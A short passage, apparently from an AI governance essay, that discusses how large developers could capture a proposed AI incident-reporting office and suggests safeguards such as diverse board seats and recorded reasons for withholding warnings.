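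That dependence could also let large firms capture the office. They would supply most of its reports, much of its expertise and perhaps its employees' next jobs. Wei and Heim warn that a relationship as close as the one between the FAA and the airlines, which helped their voluntary schemes, could raise this concern in AI. Even without bribes, staff who feared losing a developer's cooperation might word a warning so gently that the clinic did not realise it applied to its own backups. Seats on the board for hospitals, banks and small software firms would help, as would a rule that staff record their reasons whenever they decide not to publish.
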